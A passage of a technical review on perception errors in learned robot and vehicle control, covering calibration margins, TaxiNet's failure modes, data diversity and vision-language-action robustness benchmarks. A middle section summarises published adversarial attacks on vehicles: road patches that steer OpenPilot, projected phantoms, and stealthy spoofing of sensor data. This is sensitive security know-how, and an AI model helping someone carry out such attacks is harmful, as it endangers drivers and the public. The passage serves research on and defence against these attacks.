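With 400 simulated rooms and ε set to 15%, averaging the errors over rooms and robot positions gave a margin of 5 centimetres, while taking the worst error in each room over 2,000 positions gave 75 centimetres. The larger margin doesn't depend on how often the robot visits each position, so it remains valid for a new planner.

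Dixit and colleagues changed the robot's path without changing the rooms by multiplying the planner's weight on the remaining distance to the goal by ten. The table gives the results, where a misdetection means that the robot's map marked part of a chair as free space at some moment in the run. The last column shows how much the positions the robot visited differed from the calibration positions.

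| Margin based on | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with a misdetection | Runs with a collision | Difference in positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1 | 54% | 14% | 2.09 |
| Average error | 10 | 64% | 2% | 2.72 |
| Worst error in each room | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.48 |
| Worst error in each room | 10 | 2% | 0% | 2.04 |

With the average-based margin, the shift in positions came with more misdetections but far fewer collisions. The paper says that a larger shift led to more collisions, which doesn't match these figures. An undetected chair matters only if the robot hits it, and the second planner may have chosen paths that avoided the undetected parts. With about 100 rooms per setting, the rise from 54% to 64% could also be due to chance.

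Part of the gap between the 54% and the 15% target would appear even without a shift. The average-based method limits errors averaged over positions, while the test counts any error during a whole run, and each run has many chances for an error. The comparison still shows that an average error rate is the wrong thing to guarantee for a machine that must complete a whole run.

Dixit and colleagues repeated the comparison on a physical robot in 30 room layouts. With the average-based margin, the robot had a misdetection in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. With the worst-case margin, it stayed safe in 90% of trials. The layouts had four to eight chairs, but the calibration rooms had only one to five, so the 85% guarantee did not strictly apply.

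The large margin narrows a 1.8-metre passage to about 0.4 metres. The robot can still get through many rooms because it combines views, treating a spot as occupied only if every enlarged box so far has covered it. The method protects against a new controller but not against unfamiliar surroundings, because it assumes that obstacles are stationary and that new rooms are of the same kind as the calibration rooms.

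### Too few images to measure the error

To estimate R, engineers need images that the network was not trained on. With 50 such images and independent, normally distributed errors, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of √(2/49), or about 20%. About one estimate in twenty will be either more than 36% too low or more than 43% too high. Reducing the standard error to 10% takes about 200 images.

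An error of this size has little effect on a filter's accuracy. In the scalar example with a true R of 1, estimates of 0.8 and 1.2 give gains of 0.64 and 0.56 instead of 0.60, and the mean squared error rises by less than 1%. The error in R affects the filter's confidence bounds more, because their width depends directly on R.

Consecutive video frames contain less information than independent frames because their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.9 between one frame and the next and decays exponentially with time, 50 frames give about as much information about the error variance as six independent ones, and the variance estimate has a standard error of nearly 60%.

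Rare mistakes cause even more trouble. Suppose one image in a hundred produces errors with ten times the usual standard deviation. These images double the true variance, but about 60% of 50-image samples contain none of them. Even if engineers find no gross mistakes in 50 independent images, they can only conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 6%. An aircraft that takes one picture per second could therefore still make a gross mistake every 17 seconds on average.

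Dean and colleagues point out that resampling the same data, a common way to judge the uncertainty of an estimate, generally doesn't reliably estimate the largest error. They also note that some other measures of extreme risk need billions of samples to guarantee 99.999% reliability.

Errors measured on the training images understate the errors on new images, because training fits the network to the noise in those images too. For a linear fit with k parameters, m examples and a noise variance of σ², the average squared error is σ²(1 − k/m) on the training examples and σ²(1 + k/m) on new measurements of the same scenes. With 20 parameters and 100 examples, the error on new measurements is 50% larger than the training error.

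A large network may reproduce the positions in its training data almost exactly. Engineers who estimated R from the training images would then get a value near zero and set the filter's gain close to one, so the filter would pass on nearly all of the camera error. A modest held-out set would reveal the mistake, even though adding more training images of the same kind would not.

Holding images back to choose the margin leaves fewer for training. Dixit and colleagues also measured this trade-off, by dividing 400 rooms between retraining the network and choosing the margin.

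| Rooms for retraining | Rooms for choosing the margin | Margin | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% |

No collisions occurred in any of the three settings, so the effect of having too few calibration rooms was excessive caution. The researchers wanted 99% confidence that their set of rooms had not been unusually easy. Their formula requires roughly the 93rd percentile of the measured margins with 100 rooms, while the 90th is enough with 300. The higher percentile may not explain the whole difference in caution, because the network also changed between settings.

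### Finding the gaps in TaxiNet

TaxiNet's training set lacked both some positions and some conditions. Boeing gave the network to researchers at Berkeley without telling them which images it had trained on. Fremont and colleagues then searched for the gaps with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test scenes, runs them in a simulator and records where the system fails.

TaxiNet was tested in more than 4,000 random runs that varied the aircraft's sideways position, distance along the runway and heading, as well as the time of day, cloud type and amount of rain. It met the relaxed requirement in only 55% of runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. Plotting the results against each variable showed that TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, that its performance on clear afternoons rose and fell with the time of day, and that it steered the aircraft off the runway when starting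 1,350 to 1,500 metres along it.

The airport map showed the cause of the last problem, another runway that crosses at about 1,450 metres and interrupts the markings. The fluctuations on clear afternoons were harder to explain, since TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the images were brightest. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture soon after noon and that clouds made it much fainter. When they repeated the clear-sky tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

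The first search was blind, but the published figures come from a second round. By then the Berkeley researchers knew the training settings and had trained their own copy of the network. They report that the two rounds gave qualitatively similar results.

They then retrained the network on new images without increasing the size of the training set.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
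|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Sample with more images from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The number of images stayed the same, so the difference came from their coverage. Networks trained on an evenly spread sample met the requirement about as often as those trained on a random one but steered the aircraft off the runway far less often, perhaps because random sampling leaves small gaps. The retrained networks had an advantage because their training images came from the same range of conditions as the tests. The results show that the gaps in TaxiNet's training could be filled, but not how the new networks would perform in snow or at another airport.

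Adding images from a place where a network performs poorly can also make the network worse. In the last row of the table, half of the training images came from the 400 metres around the crossing. With this network, the aircraft rarely left the runway there any more, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. The network also did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another test, the researchers continued training the network trained on the random sample, using 20% more images. The success rate rose from 82% to 85% when these images came from all conditions, but fell to 73% when they came only from the crossing. A small network may lack the capacity to learn the crossing without forgetting something else, but the researchers suggest only that larger training sets may be necessary.

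### More environments or more demonstrations

The variety of training data also matters for robot policies that learn from human demonstrations. A team can record many demonstrations in a few rooms or a few in each of many rooms, and recent studies mostly find that using more rooms works better.

Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reports that performance in their tests in new settings followed roughly a power law in the number of training environments and objects. With one object per environment, the score on a water-pouring task rose from 0.14 after training in one environment to 0.74 after training in sixteen. Using four objects in each of the sixteen environments gave 0.73, so the extra objects did not help.

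Performance also levelled off at about 50 demonstrations for each pair of environment and object, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. With 32 environments, one object in each and 50 demonstrations per object, the policy succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new environments. *OXE-AugE* (2025) concludes from this work that diversity often helps more than additional demonstrations in each setting.

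Adding training environments usually also adds data, so the fairest comparisons keep the total amount of data fixed. *HubEgo-100K* describes one such study, which varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of unique samples the same. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations, and the policy trained in 104 locations performed nearly as well as one trained in the test homes.

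*Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) reports a similar result in simulation for a cup-stacking task. With a fixed set of simulated worlds, more demonstrations improved the policy at first and then made little difference. When the researchers kept the total at 1,000 demonstrations and increased the number of worlds from 10 to 1,000, success on 100 unseen scenes kept improving, even though the largest set had an average of one demonstration per world. The figure of 50 from Lin and colleagues is therefore the point at which more demonstrations stop helping, and a team with access to many environments may do well with far fewer in each.

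More data from the same worlds helped when it came from the policy's own failures. In *Real2Worlds2Real*, an automated agent recorded corrections for failed attempts and added them to the training set, which raised performance beyond the plateau. These corrections cover situations that the policy gets into but a skilled demonstrator rarely would, so they address the same shift that a new controller causes.

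New environments are expensive to arrange. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes recording each demonstration from several cameras, and argues that this adds diversity in much the same way as changing the scene. The method should help most with changes in viewpoint. *HubEgo-100K* cites earlier work in which camera position remained the hardest factor even after the training data covered backgrounds well. However, adding cameras in one kitchen doesn't provide training data from other kitchens or from the same kitchen at night.

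These results all measure whether the robot completed its task, not how accurately it estimated positions, so the numbers can't be applied to a perception map like TaxiNet's.

A team with a limited budget also has to decide what kind of variety to add. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) treats this as dividing a fixed number of new demonstrations among environmental factors, with each demonstration varying only one factor. Varying one factor at a time keeps the choice manageable but could miss failures that depend on a combination. For example, TaxiNet's errors from the aircraft's shadow occurred only when the afternoon sun shone in a clear sky.

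## Deliberate manipulation of what the camera sees

Fog, shadows and unfamiliar places mislead a network by accident, but an attacker can search for the change that misleads it most. If a change to the image is small, the network's estimate changes by roughly

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_N δ_N,

where δᵢ is the change in one pixel value and gᵢ is how strongly the estimate depends on that value. Random changes have mixed signs, so most of the terms cancel. An attacker who knows the g values can choose each δ so that its term adds to the others. If both changes have the same sum of squares, the best aimed change moves the estimate √N times as far as a typical random one. For TaxiNet's grid of 128 values, this factor is about 11. For a colour picture of 200 by 360 pixels, which has 216,000 values, it is about 465.

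Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example. Few attackers can set every pixel freely, so what they can achieve depends on where they introduce the manipulation.

### Where the manipulation enters

An attacker can change the scene in front of the camera, for example by adding a printed patch or a false road marking. The attacker doesn't need access to the vehicle but must know where it will pass and how its network responds. Many studies assume a white-box attacker, who has a copy of the network and can calculate its gradients. A black-box attacker can only feed the network images and observe its outputs.

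A projector can also put a phantom object, such as a picture of a pedestrian, on a road or wall and remove it a moment later. This works poorly in daylight. A 3,000-lumen projector that covers 4 square metres adds 750 lux. On a street lit to 10 lux, the picture is far brighter than its surroundings, but in daylight of 10,000 lux it brightens the surface by less than 8%. The phantom is also flat, so a radar or laser scanner detects only the road or wall.

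Other attacks act on the camera itself. An attacker can cause glare by aiming a bright light at the lens, but needs a clear line of sight and has to keep the light on the camera. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) proposes placing a patch on the lens so that it appears in every picture, which requires access to the vehicle beforehand. *TPatch* (2024) combines changes to the scene and the camera. Its patch stays harmless until the attacker injects a signal that distorts the camera's image, so someone who tested the patch without that signal would find nothing wrong.

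An attacker can replace whole images in the data stream between the camera and the network. This gives the attacker the most control but requires access to the vehicle's software. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, cite cases in which people installed custom firmware on a Hyundai system and a Tesla Model 3. These cases show that such access is possible, but they do not show that anyone has used it to falsify camera images on the road.

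### One pattern for many views

An attacker who edits the data stream can compute a new change for each image, but a physical pattern stays the same and has to keep working as the vehicle's view of it changes. A metre of road 40 metres ahead takes up a sixteenth of the image height it takes up at 10 metres, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers the 30 metres between those points in 1.5 seconds.

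Light and printing also limit the attacker. Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, describe the image of a patch as

I_P = H(P) × (I₁ − I₀) + I₀.

H(P) is the pattern as it appears from the camera's position, and I₀ and I₁ are images of the same scene with a black patch and a white patch, respectively. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. If, on a scale from 0 to 255, a black patch has a brightness of 20 in dim light and a white one 60, the attacker can vary the pattern's brightness only within that 40-level range.

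To keep a pattern effective as the view changes, attackers commonly optimise it over many random angles, distances and brightness levels. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes printed patches designed this way. This isn't enough against a steered vehicle, because the views depend on the steering rather than varying at random. If the patch turns the car left, the next images come from further left.

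### A dirty patch on the road

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed a patch to attack OpenPilot, an open-source system that keeps a car centred in its lane, taking the car's response into account. The patch looks like a stained road repair and bends the lane lines that the network detects. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the car 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time. Those distances take a typical car out of its lane.

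OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn, so fooling the network on one image moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 72 kilometres per hour before the next image arrives. But if every image pushes the steering further in the same direction, the sideways movement grows roughly with the cube of time and reaches about 0.8 metres after 14 images, or 0.7 seconds.

Sato and colleagues computed the patch by predicting how the car would turn and transforming recorded images to match its new position. They compared it with a patch optimised over random views of a single image and with a painted false lane line. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each succeeded.

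| Length of patch | Patch that allows for the car's response | Patch optimised over random views | Painted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The successful patches were 5.4 metres wide and 36 metres long, covering nearly 200 square metres of road. Drivers might still mistake one for a road repair. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than a quarter said they would take over the steering before the patch took effect, even for the most visible version.

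The researchers tested the attack in four ways, each of which left out part of a real attack.

| Test | What was real | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | Camera images, with the patch and the car's new path added by computer | Success in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios, after 0.9 seconds on average |
| Printed road at 1:12 scale | Printed patch and OpenPilot's own camera, which did not move | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch |
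| Driving simulator | OpenPilot's software, running in closed loop | Collision with a barrier or truck in every run |
| Toyota Camry at 45 km/h | Car, steering and brakes, with false lane positions injected into the software | Collision with cardboard boxes in all 10 runs, and in none of 10 runs without the attack |

No test combined a full-size patch, a real road and a moving car. The Camry test shows what happens once the lane estimate is wrong, but not whether a patch on a real road would cause that error. The car's other safety systems offered little protection in that test. The lane-departure warning used the same false lane estimate and did not sound. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic braking never engaged.

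The printed patch kept working under 12 lighting conditions, but the brightest was 1,210 lux, far dimmer than direct sunlight. The attackers also had a full copy of OpenPilot. Patches computed for one version of its lane network worked on other versions 63% of the time on average, so an exact copy helps but isn't essential. Other manufacturers' networks may differ more.

Simple stickers have misled a real car, though under narrower conditions. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes an earlier test in which a few small stickers led a Tesla Model S towards the adjacent lane on a stretch of road without an original lane line, which lane keeping is not designed to handle. Where real lane lines were present, a 12-metre painted line rarely misled OpenPilot. The paper nevertheless presents painted lines as the more serious problem because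 they are much easier to put down.

### Most changes do no harm

The results for OpenPilot also show that most pixel changes have little effect. Sato and colleagues compressed the images, reduced their colour depth, blurred them and added random noise to test whether this would disrupt the patch. At mild settings, the car stayed in its lane in every scenario without an attack, even though these operations change pixels across the whole image. The attack still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios.

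Feedback also averages out many of the errors that get through, as long as they vary independently from one image to the next. An attacker must therefore push the estimate in a harmful direction and keep it there.

Earlier attacks on DroNet, a network that steers drones, pushed its output as far as possible from the correct answer, in whichever direction that was. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) points out that an attack without a chosen direction can even help its target. The paper's method instead computes several patches and their positions in the image together, so that an attacker with a copy of the network can choose where the drone goes.

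### Patches against visual odometry and depth estimates

Visual odometry is an attractive target because it adds up many small movements. Over 270 images, an error of 1 millimetre per image that always points the same way grows to 27 centimetres, whereas independent random errors ten times as large typically grow to only 16 centimetres.

Nemcovsky and colleagues computed patches that make this sum as wrong as possible for TartanVO, a learned visual odometry network. In a computer-generated city, they placed a patch 30 metres square on a building, where it filled 22% of the image on average. Random patterns had little effect, but the computed ones substantially increased the position error, even on flights not used to compute them.

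A simulated drone then steered by these estimates over ten flights of 45 metres, and the patch again made its estimated path diverge from the true one. Sato and colleagues had made OpenPilot crash into simulated barriers two years earlier, although the drone paper suggests that its own attack may be the first adversarial attack on a closed-loop control system.

The evidence from a real drone is weaker. Nemcovsky and colleagues recorded 48 indoor flights of about 1.6 metres each and digitally inserted the patch into the images. The patch could not affect the drone's motion, so this was an open-loop test. The test also left out printing and lighting problems, except those that the formula for I_P represents.

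Systems that track distinctive features are vulnerable too. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori used a patch whose content moves steadily in one direction, so that the camera seems to move differently from how it does. This caused serious errors in the estimated position, but only in simulation.

Similar patches can distort estimates of distance. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) uses printed patterns to attack networks that estimate depth from a single image. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 40 metres from an obstacle, but the network estimates 60 metres. The controller would then calculate that it has three seconds before impact instead of two. Khazraei and colleagues note that work on depth and distance has mostly examined the network's output alone, not how the machine then moves.

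### Tests on commercial traffic-sign systems

Attacks on traffic signs have been tested more on real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently misled a commercial recognition system in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to its internal design.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) ran a broader test of published attacks on commercial systems and found that, overall, they succeeded much less often than expected. Detectors used in research can appear far more vulnerable. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites natural-looking patches that succeed more than 80% of the time against YOLOv3, a widely used object detector.

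Attacks still worked reliably against certain functions of commercial systems. The paper attributes much of the difference to spatial memorisation, where the system remembers a sign after detecting it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must then prevent even a brief detection, so a patch that works in most images can still fail against the car. For example, if a patch hides the sign in 90% of images, independently of each other, and one detection is enough for the system to remember it, the chance of hiding the sign through 20 images is only 12%.

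Memory instead helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If errors in successive images were independent, a false sign that fools the network in 10% of images would have an 88% chance of entering the memory within 20 images. In practice, these errors are correlated and a system may require several detections, so both effects are likely to be smaller.

These tests used real vehicles, but sign recognition doesn't estimate the car's position, so the low success rate says little about lane keeping.

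### What makes an attack stealthy

Many attacks produce estimates that an anomaly detector could flag as implausible. Khazraei and colleagues asked whether an attacker could drive a machine far off course while all its readings looked normal. Their attacker replaces images in the data stream and, where necessary, falsifies the other sensors' readings.

Stealth can be defined by comparing how often a detector raises an alarm during an attack (its detection rate) with how often it does so in normal operation (its false-alarm rate). Under a strictly stealthy attack, no possible detector has a detection rate higher than its false-alarm rate, so none does better than random guessing. Under an ε-stealthy attack, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most ε. If ε is 0.05, a detector that raises false alarms 5% of the time can detect the attack at most 10% of the time.

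The attacker makes every sensor report the state x − s instead of the true state x. The offset s starts very small and then moves as the machine would if nobody controlled it. For a linear machine, this gives

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

s(t+1) = A s(t).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the motion of the false state e = x − s:

e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t) + w(t).

This is the same equation that describes a system that is not under attack. The controller computes u from readings of e and keeps e near zero, while the true state moves away with s. The only sign of the attack is a small jump in the readings when it begins.

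In an unstable machine, s grows exponentially. The paper's example is a pendulum balanced upright, with a camera that measures its angle. The pendulum's linearised equations imply that an offset of 0.001 radians grows to one radian in about two seconds. In a stable machine, s shrinks and the true state returns to normal.

A constant cross-track bias on TaxiNet is the simplest such attack because it leaves s unchanged. To hide a heading bias, the attacker must also fake the sideways drift that the bias implies, by falsifying the cross-track position a little more each second.

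### The controller's strength and the attacker's knowledge

For a linear machine, the subtraction works with any controller that keeps the healthy machine stable. Nonlinear machines are harder to attack because their motion doesn't divide exactly into e and s. Gravity's pull on a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle, so a rod really leaning by one radian reacts differently from the nearly upright rod in the false images. The mismatch disturbs the false state and could trigger a detector.

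Khazraei and colleagues find that, for nonlinear machines, faster recovery in normal operation makes a stealthy attack easier, because a controller that quickly corrects disturbances also suppresses the one the attack introduces. This is not a reason to weaken the controller, since a machine that recovers slowly performs worse even without an attacker.

The attacker must know the machine's equations of motion but doesn't need a copy of the perception network. If the machine is linear, the attacker doesn't need to know its current state either. Knowing the state of a nonlinear machine helps, because an attacker with an exact estimate can calculate the mismatch and cancel it. Without an exact estimate, the attack becomes easier to detect as the attacker pushes the machine further.

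The attacker also needs convincing images of the false position. Khazraei and colleagues made them for a simulated car by shifting the road image sideways. A printed patch could hardly produce the right shift in every image, and the researchers expect an attacker to need access to the data stream. The theory also covers end-to-end controllers, but a vision-language-action model that handles objects on a cluttered table would be harder to attack, because the attacker would have to falsify the whole scene and predict how each object moves when the robot touches it.

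### How far the theory applies to vehicles

All the eigenvalues in the paper's linearised car model equal one, so a false heading makes the car drift at a steady rate, and an ordinary car is not unstable in the way a balanced pendulum is. The simulated car travels at 25 metres per second and the attack starts with a heading offset of 0.001 radians, so the sideways offset grows by 2.5 centimetres per second. At that rate, the car takes about 29 seconds to move the 0.735 metres that Sato and colleagues require on a highway.

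In 1,000 simulated runs, two standard detectors raised no more alarms during the attack than before it. The paper's proof for linear controllers assumes an eigenvalue larger than one, but the subtraction above also works for a steady drift.

The paper also checks a condition on its learned controller but makes an arithmetic error. It gives a value of 0.0106, below the limit of 0.032, but the published inputs give about 0.032, which leaves no margin. The error matters little for the linear model, because the false state follows the healthy equation exactly with any controller.

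The size of the random disturbances matters more. The simulation randomly disturbs the car's heading every hundredth of a second, with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees), which is a lot for a real road. With so much noise, the best possible detector could beat guessing by at most about 6 percentage points. If the disturbances were ten times smaller, this limit would rise to 52 points. The attacker could build the offset up gradually or start with a smaller one, although starting smaller would make the car drift more slowly.

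A real car may also have sensors that the attacker doesn't control. The simulated attack falsified both the camera and the heading sensor, but an independent source of position could reveal the difference between x and e. An attentive driver could also see through the windscreen that the car is leaving its lane.

A vehicle that doesn't meet the paper's conditions may still be vulnerable, because the conditions are sufficient for an attack but not necessary. Khazraei and colleagues expect a machine that is stable without control to be protected, but they leave a formal analysis to future work.

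### Demonstrations and recorded incidents

Researchers ran the experiments on patches, signs and falsified images, mostly in simulation or on recorded images. The traffic-sign tests and the test in which a Tesla followed stickers used real cars. These experiments show that an attack is feasible under certain conditions, but they don't measure how often anyone attempts one on public roads.

Crash records may not show how common such attacks are, because a projected image disappears, unlike a road patch, and a car misled by false data could look like one whose network made a mistake. However, leaving an obstacle in the lane is an easier way to cause a crash than covering 200 square metres of road with a computed pattern.

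## Which input inaccuracies do most harm in closed-loop tests

Researchers compare the harm from different inaccuracies by changing one condition at a time, keeping the task the same and counting how often the machine still succeeds. Most recent tests use robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. These models don't output a position estimate, so the tests measure task success instead of perception error.

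Many of the tests build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. The tasks come in four suites of ten, one with longer tasks than the others. A fixed scene camera shows the whole workspace, and a wrist camera shows the area around the gripper. The best open models complete 93 to 98% of the standard tasks.

### Eleven changes to the robot's setup

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, kept LIBERO's tasks fixed and changed only the robot's hardware and setup. They varied eleven properties at five severity levels and tested nine models with 500 attempts per condition, or 881,500 in total. Their pooled results cover the eight models they tested on all four suites.

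Without any change, these models succeeded in 93.2% of attempts. Success fell to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. The table shows the results for each property at the middle level.

| What changed | Size of the change | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera's position | 20° around the workspace, and nearer or farther by about a fifth | 44.8% |
| Scene camera's orientation | 10° | 59.6% |
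| Robot's base | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2% |
| Direction of commanded movements | 10° | 75.2% |
| Scene camera's field of view | 8° wider or narrower | 77.7% |
| Control rate | 50 commands per second instead of 20 | 78.6% |
| Table height | 4 cm | 84.6% |
| Size of gripper pads | 15% | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera's mount | 4° and 10 mm | 89.0% |
| Strength of commanded movements | 20% | 90.8% |
| Noise in the arm's reported pose | 10 mm and 2° | 93.1% |

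Moving the scene camera did the most harm. The move put an object the task required out of view in only about 5% of the attempts with altered cameras. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, fell to 23% success on one suite at the second-highest level of camera movement even though every necessary object stayed in view, because it could not use the information in the image from the new angle.

The most harmful inaccuracy differs between models. Averaged over all five levels, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did worst when the wrist camera's mount changed (67% success), Cosmos Policy when the control rate changed (42%), and X-VLA when the scene camera moved (30%). On one suite, moving the scene camera by 5° cut X-VLA's success from 98% to 38%. Rotating X-VLA's commands, however, barely reduced its success. X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, while the other models output a movement from the current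 position. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error.

Training also changes which inaccuracies do most harm. OFT-Plus has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT, but its developers trained it further on scenes with varied camera views and other changes. It succeeded in 79% of attempts with a moved scene camera, compared with 59% for OpenVLA-OFT. It did no better than OpenVLA-OFT with a twisted wrist camera, which its training hadn't covered.

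### Why noise in the arm's reported pose did no harm

Two of the eight models never use the arm's reported pose, so noise in it can't affect them. Five others lost at most 4 percentage points even at the highest noise level (standard deviations of 50 millimetres and 8°). X-VLA, which needs the reported pose to place its targets, lost 20 points.

In these tests, only the model received the noisy pose. The low-level controller, which turns the model's commands into joint movements, still had the true values. Cui and colleagues therefore ran a control test with OpenVLA-OFT on one suite, adding the same noise to the controller's estimate of the arm's state. They made 100 attempts at each noise level.

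| Position noise | Success with noise in the report to the model | Success with noise in the controller's state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 98.2% | 99% |
| 5 mm | 97.0% | 98% |
| 10 mm | 97.2% | 89% |
| 20 mm | 96.0% | 47% |

The camera images show the arm, so the model has a second source of information about the arm's state. The controller has no camera, so when the state it receives is wrong, it moves the arm to the wrong place. On a real robot, a faulty joint sensor would affect both the model and the controller, so the main test, which found no harm, understates the danger.

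Noise can greatly harm a policy that receives numerical readings instead of images. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a simulated running robot's score fell from 5,751 to 901 when testers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to its readings. Adding the same amount of noise to its actions reduced the score only to 3,790, though the same standard deviation doesn't mean the two disturbances were equally strong.

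### Old, missing and corrupted images

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) leaves the robot and cameras in place and interferes with the images while the robot works. In about 196,000 simulated attempts, it tests three vision-language-action models and three world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six models.

| Interference | Success |
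|---|---|
| None | 93–99% |
| Temporary blackouts or noise | 68–86% |
| One camera's images out of date | 17–35% |
| One camera's images missing | 10–29% |

The results for old images combine three fixed delays with frozen images and replays of earlier ones, so they don't show the effect of an ordinary short delay. Blackouts and noise may have done less harm mainly because they were temporary, just as brief errors barely move the aircraft in TaxiNet.

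An out-of-date camera image can harm control more than a missing one. The three vision-language-action models succeeded in 21 to 37% of attempts when the scene camera's images were out of date, compared with 43 to 49% when those images were missing. An old image looks normal, so the model has no cue to rely on the other camera. But the three world-action models did better with old scene images than with missing ones, and *LIBERO-VPro* suggests that they depend more on receiving the usual set of views.

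For five of the six models, problems with the wrist camera did more harm than problems with the scene camera. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 11% of attempts with old wrist images and 37% with old scene images. This seems to conflict with *LIBERO-RIG*, where moving the scene camera did far more harm than moving the wrist camera, but the two tests disturbed the wrist camera differently. A wrist camera twisted by 4° still gives a current view of the gripper, whereas a frozen image doesn't show how the gripper has moved.

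Cui and colleagues also tested delay. When commands took effect 400 milliseconds late, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% to 1%, the worst result of any fault they measured. They left delay out of their final benchmark and its table of eleven changes because software can remove the problem by waiting until the arm has settled before planning the next movement.

Old images also explain much of the damage from a low control rate. At five commands per second, pooled success was 15.3%. OpenVLA-OFT normally carries out eight movements before it processes a new image. These take 0.4 seconds at the usual control rate but 1.6 seconds at the low one. In a smaller test, giving the model four times as long to finish raised its success rate from 10% to 21% of normal. Letting it process a new image about every 0.4 seconds raised it to 80% of normal.

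LingBot-VA, one of the world-action models, can generate predicted images. When *LIBERO-VPro* gave the model an initial real image and then only its own predictions, its success rate fell from 97% to 54%. On the long tasks, the rate fell to 22% because errors in each predicted image carried over into the next.

### Success with the target hidden

*LIBERO-VPro* also covers up the target object in the images, completely in some tests. The models still succeeded in 81 to 93% of attempts.

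This could mean that the models cope well with missing information or that they have memorised where the objects usually are. To separate these explanations, *LIBERO-VPro* puts another object in the target's usual position and keeps the target visible elsewhere. OpenVLA-OFT then succeeded in only 4% of attempts and π0.5 in 22%, whereas both succeeded in about 93% when the added object merely had the target's colour. The gripper also touched only the wrong object much more often when that object was in the target's usual position, as expected if the models had memorised positions.

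*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. Adding distracting objects had little effect on several models, but moving the target sharply reduced their success.

The models did use the images to guide the gripper. When *LIBERO-VPro* hid parts of the area where the gripper meets the object, success fell to between 16 and 72%, and hiding the gripper reduced it most. A ranking based on these tests would therefore put a hidden target among the mildest faults, but that holds only where the target is in its usual place. In a kitchen where people move things around, the same models could fail even with a perfect view.

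### Tests on a real arm

*LIBERO-VPro* repeats some of the tests on a real arm, with two models, two tasks and ten attempts per condition. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

| Condition | π0.5, pick and place | LaWAM, pick and place | π0.5, move an object | LaWAM, move an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Scene camera black | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target hidden from the scene camera only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
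| Another object in the target's usual place | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scene camera one planning cycle late | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

Outside simulation, one of 40 attempts succeeded when one camera's image was black, so the simulated result was not just an artefact of the simulator. Three succeeded when the target was hidden from one camera, a far lower rate than the 52 to 70% in simulated tests where the two cameras disagreed. Simulation may therefore understate some kinds of harm.

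The effect of delay depended on the task. Delay did not affect π0.5 when it only had to move an object, but the model usually failed when it had to grasp, carry and place one. Ten attempts per condition can reveal only large differences. Even a model that failed all ten times could have a true success rate of about 25%.

### Camera view, light and appearance

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), by Xie and colleagues, new table textures and new camera orientations reduced a real robot's success rate the most, to 52.8% and 45.8% respectively. Adding a new background or new distracting objects to a new table texture made little further difference. In simulation, new lighting and distracting objects did less harm than new textures and camera positions.

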